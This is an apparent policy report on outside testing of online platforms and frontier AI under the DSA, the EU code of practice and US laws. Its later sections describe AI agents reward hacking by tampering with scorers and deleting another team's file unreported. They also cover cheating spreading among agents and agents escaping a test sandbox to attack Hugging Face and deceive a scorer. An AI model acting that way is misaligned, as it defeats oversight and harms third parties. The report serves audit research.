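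Regulators can investigate further when an outside experiment finds an unexplained difference. The Commission or the responsible national regulator can require a platform to explain the design, logic, functioning and testing of its algorithms, according to the text of the law in Hannes Snellman's *Art. 40 DSA*.

### The fine against X

On 5 December 2025, the Commission fined X €120 million, the first penalty under the DSA. It found that X's blue checkmarks misled users, that its advertising archive was inadequate, and that it had failed to give researchers access to public data. The failure to give researchers access accounted for €40 million of the fine.

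In January 2026, Republicans on the US House Judiciary Committee released a partly redacted copy of the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 5.12.2025* (2025), before the Commission had published its reasons. It states that X's duties began on 28 August 2023. Marsh and Seiling (2026), in *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40*, report that for five months after that, X had no defined process for assessing applications and approved none. In May 2024, its acceptance rate was 4.7%. X mentioned only three employees who assessed applications, all part-time. It often asked applicants for more information on one point and then rejected them on another. The access it granted was equivalent to a package that anyone could buy for $5,000 a month.

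X's grounds for rejecting applicants are stronger evidence that it broke the law than a low acceptance rate, because some applicants may not have qualified. X turned down researchers outside the EU, although Article 40(12) does not require them to live there. It also wanted research to be "directly and exclusively" about systemic risks in the EU. The Commission rejected this reading. A study of election manipulation in several countries can qualify if the wider comparison helps explain threats to elections in the EU.

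Most important for auditors, the Commission concluded that a contractual ban on independent data collection by qualified researchers, including scraping, is "in direct contradiction with Art. 40.12". Researchers don't have to ask the platform first, because waiting for permission could cause an undue delay. X can still detect and block a scraper, and the researchers would then have to show that they qualify. A block of even a few days could ruin an experiment that compares feeds day by day, so an auditor may prefer to establish eligibility beforehand. None of the measures that Marsh and Seiling list would oblige X to accept accounts with false identities.

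On 16 July 2026, the Commission accepted X's plan to comply with the Digital Services Act. According to the European Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026), X will process applications faster, give eligible researchers free access to public data, and stop prohibiting them from scraping it. The board of national regulators had considered the plan insufficient, objecting particularly to the arrangements for auditing it. X had six months to carry out the plan and then had to submit an independent audit, so in December 2026 it was too early to judge the results.

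X and its owner, Elon Musk, have asked the EU's General Court to annul the decision. On 24 September 2026, the US government applied to intervene on their side. The U.S. Department of Justice's *United States Files Request to Intervene in Case Brought by X Corp* (2026) argues that the Commission overreached its jurisdiction and wrongly held Musk and separate companies responsible for X. The Commission said the next day that it was ready to defend its position in court (Cook and Chan, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*, 2026). If the court annulled the decision because the Commission had pursued the wrong companies or people, it might never rule on whether platforms can prohibit scraping.

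The Commission has pursued companies other than X over access to public data. AliExpress made binding commitments on researcher access in June 2025, and in October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok and Meta had not given researchers adequate access.

### A researchers' victory in Berlin

Researchers can also go to court themselves, at least in Germany. Democracy Reporting International, a nonprofit, wanted X's public data to look for coordinated fake activity and foreign interference around Hungary's 2026 election, but X refused. On 17 February 2026, Berlin's Higher Regional Court ordered X to provide access through its API, without quotas, until 30 June.

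*How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X's Data* (Alvarado Rincón, Ruf and Bering, 2026) describes the case from the winning side. According to this account, the court first had to decide whether it could hear the case, because companies usually have to be sued where they are established, and X is established in Ireland. The court treated the refusal of data as a tort, a civil wrong that people can bring to court in their own country. This matters because few research projects can afford to sue in Ireland, where litigation is expensive and most of the largest platforms have their European headquarters.

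The court then held that Article 40(12) gives researchers a right they can enforce themselves, without waiting for the Commission to act. It rejected X's arguments that organisations could not qualify as researchers and that Democracy Reporting International was an activist group with political aims.

This was an urgent order, and other German courts are free to disagree with it. Peers notes that the EU's own courts have not settled whether private parties can enforce the DSA. German courts also generally expect applicants for urgent orders to act within a month or two. Democracy Reporting International had lost an earlier case against X, over data on a German election, because it waited too long. For the Hungarian study, it gave X strict deadlines and went to court as soon as X refused.

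The order covered public data, which can reveal coordinated accounts but not how often X's algorithm recommended their posts to different kinds of users. To measure that, an auditor would still need test accounts, volunteers or non-public data.

### The first applications for non-public data

The route to non-public data has been slow. According to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026), national regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026, nearly seven months after the route opened. Most sought data from social media platforms, on subjects such as illegal content, advertising transparency and AI features. By mid-September, regulators had not approved any application, according to Bruns. Some may still have been under review, because regulators often go through several rounds of questions with applicants.

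One early rejection shows how demanding the process is. In *If at first you don't succeed*, Goanta and Iamnitchi describe their team's request for TikTok data on paid political content around Romania's 2024 presidential election. They wanted public posts that TikTok's research interface did not supply reliably, and non-public data such as reported content and internal moderator guidelines. They applied through the Dutch regulator on 28 October 2025, the day the portal opened. The Irish regulator, which decides on requests to TikTok, rejected the application on 19 February 2026.

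The application failed five of the seven conditions. The applicants worked full-time at two universities, but they did not prove that they qualified as vetted researchers, because their documents were not in an official language of the deciding authority. They also said too little about their independence from commercial interests, their data security, their need for the requested data and time frames, and how they would publish results without exposing personal data.

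None of these failures concerned the research question. Goanta and Iamnitchi conclude that they had written a research proposal when they needed a legal application, prepared with help from their universities' lawyers and data protection officers. They also applied before the regulators published much of their guidance, so later applicants may do better.

Even a successful applicant would have to plan far ahead, because the regulator's decision alone can take 80 working days, or 16 weeks. The platform can then ask for changes to the request and propose mediation. Under the European Commission's rules, commercial concerns don't automatically justify refusing data, but they can lead to stricter conditions, such as requiring researchers to analyse the data in a secure environment. An auditor who wants to compare TikTok with Instagram must also apply separately for each.

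Non-public data could answer some questions better than any outside experiment. AlgorithmWatch, the research and advocacy group that published *Are Google AI Overviews killing media pluralism?*, made one of the first requests for such data, to investigate whether Google's AI summaries take readers away from news sites. If Google first showed the summaries to a random share of its users, comparing their clicks with everyone else's would largely answer that question. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, write that AlgorithmWatch is already using this kind of access, but AlgorithmWatch's announcement mentions only a request.

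### What the yearly statutory audits examine

The statutory auditor that a company hires each year under Article 37 of the DSA can examine internal data and question staff, unlike a black-box auditor. But the statutory auditor assesses whether the company meets its duties under the DSA, and a company can meet a duty to assess a risk without showing that users are safe. Scott and Jahangir (2026) caution in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* that neither the audits nor the companies' own risk assessments address whether firms are keeping users safe.

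Statutory auditors sometimes reach conclusions their clients dislike. In 2026, FTI Consulting rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row, rejecting the site's arguments against site-wide age verification. Pornhub had not introduced it after the first negative rating, and only a regulator can penalize a breach that an audit documents.

In its latest risk assessment, TikTok said it had labelled 75.7 million videos as AI-generated in the year to March 2026, about 70% of them automatically. Without knowing how many AI-generated videos TikTok hosts, readers cannot tell whether it labels most of them or very few. In a black-box experiment, an auditor could upload a varied set of videos known to be AI-generated, mixed with real ones, and count the labels. If TikTok labelled 70 of 100 AI-generated videos, its true rate for videos of that kind would probably be between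 60% and 79%. The real videos would show how often it applies the label by mistake.

The statutory auditor could then look for the cause, for example by checking whether TikTok's software fails on videos from certain AI tools. Solarova and colleagues propose including behavioural tests in the yearly review, which would combine the two methods.

### ChatGPT as a search engine

The Commission added ChatGPT to its list of very large online search engines on 31 August 2026. The service had until January 2027 to comply with the additional duties, according to *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. So in early December 2026, researchers could not yet use Article 40 of the Act to demand data from OpenAI.

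The designation rests on ChatGPT's search function, which has 159.1 million users in the EU. Many ChatGPT conversations involve no web search, and it is uncertain how far the new duties extend to them. For example, Stan (2026) writes in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform* that a request to name the candidates in a local election should be covered, while a conversation about whom to vote for may not be. Vermeulen and Lemoine see room for a wider reading, because OpenAI must also assess risks from "related systems", which could include the chat function.

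This boundary creates a problem for paired tests. Suppose an auditor sends ChatGPT the same election question from accounts with different ages, and ChatGPT searches the web more often for the older accounts. If the auditor keeps only the answers that used search, to study only the regulated service, the two groups may no longer be comparable. The auditor should keep all the answers and report whether each one used search as a separate outcome.

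From January, vetted researchers will be able to request non-public data from OpenAI, through Ireland's regulator if the company's EU base is there. The data could include how ChatGPT selects, ranks and cites sources, and the results of OpenAI's own A/B tests. OpenAI will also have to publish an archive of the ads in ChatGPT. Auditors could use it to identify advertised products and then test whether ChatGPT's answers favour them.

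The right to public data is harder to apply to a chatbot. A post on X exists whether or not a researcher collects it, but ChatGPT writes an answer only when someone asks. If these answers count as publicly accessible data, the Commission's reasoning in the X case suggests that OpenAI could not enforce its ban on automated extraction against qualified researchers. If they don't, Article 40(12) will give chatbot auditors little protection.

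### The United Kingdom's unfinished framework

The UK has no equivalent of Article 40 in operation. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lets ministers make regulations requiring online services to give information to researchers studying online safety, but researchers cannot use this power to demand data themselves. In September 2026, an independent taskforce was still proposing steps towards a framework for access. Gardener (2026), in *Taskforce publishes final report on improving access to social media data*, reports the taskforce's conclusion that researchers still face significant barriers.

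In *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*, the taskforce's lead author, Boutopoulou (2026), asks who will be able to check whether new protections for children work. Meta has agreed, subject to court approval, to introduce default time limits and restrictions on late-night use for American teenagers, and the British government expects similar measures in the UK. Auditors could use test accounts to check whether the limits switch on, but they would need data from Meta or from teenagers themselves to learn whether teenagers then spend less time on the apps or turn the limits off.

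## What can these experiments add to oversight of frontier AI models?

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Developers control most of the evidence about the safety of these models, because they run the main tests themselves and decide which outsiders may see their internal systems. But anyone who can buy access to the finished product can test it without asking the developer. Such a test can show whether the product matches the developer's promises, treats users alike and stays the same after release, though not how the developer trained the model or uses it internally.

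### What outsiders can check without permission

Developers usually publish a safety report with a new model, including figures such as the share of dangerous requests the model refuses. Suppose the reported share is 99%. An auditor writes 400 new requests of the same kind, sends them from ordinary accounts, and receives 12 harmful answers. If the model failed 1% of the time, the auditor would expect four harmful answers, and would get 12 or more in only about one in a thousand such audits.

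This would not prove the report wrong, because the auditor's requests may be harder than the developer's, or the auditor's grading stricter. The developer may also have tested the bare model, while the auditor tested an app with its own hidden instructions and filters. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for third-party audits of AI developers, notes that public information rarely includes the exact conditions of an evaluation.

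Developers could make their reported failure rates easier to check by publishing a random sample of their test requests and the grading instructions. An auditor could mix those requests with new ones and have graders score all the answers without knowing which requests were new. Suppose a developer had reported a 1% failure rate. If the model failed on 1% of the published requests and 3% of the new ones, stricter grading could not explain the gap. Either the new requests are harder, or the developer has trained the model on the published ones. If the model failed on 3% of both, the reported rate would not describe the product that people use.

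Safeguards may also be weaker in some languages than in others. To test this, an auditor can write each dangerous request in English and Hindi and send the two versions in separate conversations. Suppose the auditor tests 500 requests, and the chatbot gives harmful answers to 35 only in Hindi, 10 only in English, and 15 in both languages. Its failure rate is 10% in Hindi and 5% in English, and McNemar's test, which compares the 35 with the 10, gives a p-value below 0.001. Fluent speakers should write the Hindi versions, because a clumsy translation might confuse the chatbot or get past its filters. The auditor also needs harmless requests in both languages, since a chatbot that refuses nearly everything in Hindi would look safe on the dangerous ones.

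An auditor can use the same design to test whether a chatbot treats groups of users differently, by randomly assigning an age or a name to each account. Some differences are desirable. For example, a chatbot should be more careful with a user who says they are 14. The auditor should therefore decide beforehand which differences would count as failures.

Developers also keep changing their products after release. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit can become misleading within days or weeks. An outsider can send the same requests every week and compare the failure rates, while tests of model identity help show whether the underlying model has changed. If the developer also offers a fixed, dated version of the model, the auditor should send the requests to that version too. A shift that appears in both probably comes from the auditor's grading software. Few outsiders run such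 tests regularly. In *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring*, Concordia AI cites this gap as a reason for tracking cyber, biological, chemical and loss-of-control risks in models from 15 developers.

### A public comparison of cheating by AI agents

On 1 December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of how frontier models perform on its own safety tests. One of the tracker's 17 benchmarks measures how often agents reward hack, or cheat to complete ordinary tasks. An agent might tamper with the software that scores its work, or cross a boundary it should have respected. In one example, an agent that had to free up space in shared storage deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and did not report it.

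According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, the test puts each model through 25 scenarios in 11 software environments and repeats each variant of a scenario five times. The score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over the scenarios. The tracker had scores for 20 models at its launch, including these:

| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
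|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 models (Google) | 8.0% to 19.5% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

The large gaps between models are convincing, but the ranking of the top models is not. If every scenario had only one variant, each model made 125 runs, and GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.8% represents a single failure. One failure in 125 independent runs is compatible with a true rate of up to 4.4%, which overlaps the published confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 of 1.2% to 7.8%. Repeats of the same scenario also tend to have the same outcome, so the comparison depends heavily on which 25 scenarios Gray Swan wrote.

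For the same reason, the scores do not measure how often an agent cheats at someone's workplace. Gray Swan keeps the test items private so that developers can't train on them, but this means other researchers can't judge how realistic they are. The scores also do not rank the models on safety in general. Google's newest Gemini models were among the strongest on another of the benchmarks, which tests whether agents obey malicious instructions hidden in the material they read.

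Faisal reports that Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself, under a written conflict-of-interest policy, but also sells private evaluations to AI developers. Its home page lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind among the organizations that trust it. These ties are a reason for others to repeat the tests, though they don't obviously explain the results, since a Google model came last.

The tracker compares models, but it doesn't establish what leads an agent to cheat. To find that out, researchers have to vary the agent's situation at random. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents built on six frontier models. When the agents learned that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before seeing any teammates' work. Of the agents that saw a teammate's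 accepted cheat, 94% cheated too.

In some of the experiments, Vaid changed only the label on the teammate's cheat. Nearly every agent copied a cheat marked as accepted, and most still copied one marked as rejected. The cheating also carried over to a new problem, where 70% of agents cheated if they had earlier seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32% if they had seen an empty record. Testing agents one at a time would miss this influence from teammates. Outsiders can run these experiments without the developer's help, because they can build a team of agents from any model sold through an API.

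### What a clean record proves

Cheating in half of all runs is easy to detect. The failures that worry regulators most, such as giving usable help with a biological weapon, should be very rare, and a small test will probably find none. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still compatible with a clean record, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

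(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

| Independent trials, all without a failure | Failure rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 125 | 2.4% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% (1 in 1,000) |
| 30,000 | 0.01% (1 in 10,000) |
| 300,000 | 0.001% (1 in 100,000) |

If people hold a million conversations a day on a sensitive subject, a model that passed 3,000 trials could still fail in 1,000 of them.

At the price of Miao and colleagues' identity tests, sending 300,000 short questions would cost under $60. The same number of agent tasks would cost $300,000 at a dollar per run. Grading is also difficult. If a grading model wrongly flagged one safe answer in 1,000, people would have to read about 300 false alarms. If it also missed 15% of real failures, 3,000 trials with no flagged failures would only put an upper bound of about 0.12% on the failure rate.

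The trials must also be independent. Suppose an auditor runs 3,000 trials by sending 30 requests 100 times each, and the correlation between answers to the same request is 0.1. The design effect is then 1 + 99 × 0.1 = 10.9, so the trials provide only as much information as about 275 independent ones, and the limit rises from 0.1% to roughly 1.1%.

Comparing the rates of a rare failure between groups takes even more data than putting an upper limit on a single rate. An auditor would need about 235,000 independent conversations in each language to have an 80% chance of detecting that a safeguard fails in 2 of every 10,000 Hindi conversations and 1 of every 10,000 English ones. Outside experiments are therefore much better at finding unequal treatment when failures are common than when they are rare and catastrophic.

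Even 300,000 clean trials provide little evidence about conversations unlike those in the sample. For example, an auditor might test only short conversations when 1% of real ones run to hundreds of messages. After 3,000 clean trials, the failure rate in short conversations is probably below 0.1%, but the rate in long ones is still unknown. If the model failed in every long conversation, the overall rate could be as high as about 1.1%. The developer could draw a random sample from its own records of real use, but an outside auditor has to rely on donated conversations or guess what people ask.

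A sample of ordinary use is also the wrong basis for judging protection against deliberate misuse, because an attacker keeps trying until something works. In November 2026, Gray Swan held a competition in which people tried to get past the safeguards of 24 models. GPT-6.1 Terra was the most resistant, with 0.3% of attempts succeeding. If attempts were independent, someone who made 1,000 against it would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

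### What remains hidden inside the company

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity benchmark escaped from their isolated test environment and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board, looking for ways to deceive the benchmark's automatic scorer. No outside test of a released product could have prevented this. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that the problem arose long before the final version of the model, the version external evaluators have usually received. Apollo Research wants to become an embedded evaluator, so it has an interest in concluding that such evaluators are necessary, but the timing of the incident supports that conclusion.

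An outsider can't test an unreleased model or observe how a company's staff use one. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* therefore recommends that evaluators examine how a company monitors its internal agents and what it permits them to do. An outsider also can't inspect training data or detect an objective that a model has learned but does not reveal in its answers. Models can sometimes recognize a test and behave differently than they would in ordinary use.

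Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors need two further kinds of access. With white-box access, auditors can work directly with a model's weights and internal calculations. With what the paper calls outside-the-box access, they can read the developer's code, documentation, training data and internal test results.

An auditor who can only send prompts has to guess which ones will cause a failure. An auditor with white-box access, meaning access to the model's weights, can calculate which changes to a prompt would make a harmful answer more likely, and so find failures that a very large random sample would miss. They can also retrain the model briefly to see whether it has dangerous knowledge that it normally refuses to share, which matters if someone later steals the weights. And they can test the model without its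 filters. From outside, a refusal looks much the same whether the model or a filter produced it, but a model that doesn't reliably refuse by itself becomes dangerous once someone removes the filter.

Outside-the-box access helps auditors interpret results and choose better tests. A high score means little if the test questions were in the training data, and auditors can only confirm whether they were by checking the developer's records. Internal test results can also direct auditors to weaknesses the developer already knows about.

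Developers can reasonably object that wider access increases the risk of leaks. Casper and colleagues reply that auditors could work on secured computers at the developer's offices, or through an interface that runs their calculations without letting them copy the model. They also want auditors to disclose what access they had, so that readers don't mistake a black-box test that found no problems for a full inspection.

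### Why keep testing from outside?

The case for giving evaluators deeper access is strong, but most of it concerns questions that black-box experiments were never meant to answer, so it doesn't make outside tests unnecessary. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit because it provides concrete evidence about the system itself. Outside tests are also easy to repeat and work the same way on any kind of model. The paper goes too far when it says their results are guaranteed to reflect how a system behaves in practice, because apps often differ from APIs. But an auditor who tests the consumer app from ordinary accounts comes closer to what users experience than one who receives a special copy of the model.

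Outsiders are also more independent. A developer that grants access chooses the evaluators and negotiates the terms. Brundage and colleagues write that developers can strongly influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use non-public information. Anthropic announced in October 2026 that it had begun giving employee-like access to staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), METR will publish the results of its risk assessments. In *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, Aswad (2026) questions whether Anthropic's approach will create meaningful oversight.

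More than 100 researchers and leaders of organizations signed an open letter on this problem, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They ask that evaluators keep full editorial control, have no other significant business with the company and accept no payment that depends on their findings. These conditions would reduce the conflict of interest, but evaluators would still need the company's permission. An outsider can run an experiment through an ordinary subscription without that permission, although the company may ban the account if it discovers the test.

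These experiments are also harder for a company to anticipate. A company that has hosted an evaluator for months knows roughly what the evaluator will examine, but it can't predict when an anonymous customer will send 3,000 questions about medication in Hindi, or how that customer will phrase them.

Brundage and colleagues rank audits in four "AI Assurance Levels" according to how much confidence they justify. At level 1, the best of current practice, auditors rely heavily on the company's information and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. Level 2 requires them to see more non-public information and examine the whole company. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a baseline for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. At level 4, auditors could rule out any deception by the company serious enough to affect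 their conclusions.

By their definition, an audit requires deep access to non-public information, so an outside experiment alone would not qualify. But they also want continuous automated monitoring of fast-changing features, including API behavior, between the deeper reviews. Outsiders could do this monitoring and could also help at the lower levels, where auditors largely have to trust the company. For example, an auditor could run an identity test from anonymous accounts to check whether the public product matches the model copy the company supplied. If it didn't, the auditor would have to find out why before applying conclusions about the copy to the product.

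### What current rules require

None of the main rules for frontier models requires a randomized test of the deployed product by people whom the developer did not choose. The rules differ in how much room they leave for one:

| Rule | Independent testing of the deployed product |
|---|---|
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Absent from the published commitments, but an auditor could include it |
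| EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice | Signatories must give independent evaluators access after release, with exceptions |
| California's SB 53 | Absent, but developers must disclose how far they used outside evaluators |
| New York's RAISE Act | Absent |

SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the Accord in September 2026. In December, they agreed to hire an external auditor and form an internal team to monitor model safety by the end of the month, and to set minimum internal standards for technical controls by 31 January 2027. The pledges are voluntary and set no date for the auditors to finish (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). Companies also face no penalty for missing the deadlines (Faisal, 2026, *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*). The published commitments do not specify what the auditors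 must examine, so a company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract for a document review. The White House has considered making the framework binding (Open Magazine, *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*), and doing so would be an opportunity to add tests of the product.

The EU's code of practice, published in July 2025, is the most favourable to outside testing. Developers can sign it voluntarily to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories to its safety chapter must generally have independent evaluators test a model that may pose systemic risks. After release, they must also give a suitable number of independent evaluators free access to the model, including a version with fewer safeguards, and publish criteria for choosing among applicants. If these evaluators follow certain rules, signatories may not retaliate against them for testing the model or publishing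 results, which gives the evaluators a limited safe harbour.

The code has gaps that matter for these experiments. Signatories can skip the outside evaluation if a model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they search for qualified evaluators and find none. Evaluators may be given access to the model through an API, which doesn't guarantee that they can test the consumer app. The code also focuses on large-scale dangers, such as weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation, so it gives little help to someone testing whether a chatbot treats job applicants equally. ChatGPT's duties under the DSA cover a wider range of harms, but only for its search function and perhaps related systems.

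The two best-known American state laws on frontier AI rely mainly on disclosure. Under SB 53, which California passed in 2025, large developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and report serious safety incidents. When they release a new frontier model, they must also state how much they involved third-party evaluators, but they can report that they involved none. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar.

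Outside tests have one possible legal use under SB 53. The law forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from their models, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. If a developer claimed that its safeguards reliably blocked help with biological weapons, and an outside test found that they often failed, California's attorney general would have grounds to investigate. The test alone would probably not win the case, because the law excuses statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. To show that the developer knew its safeguards were unreliable, the state would need the company's internal test results.
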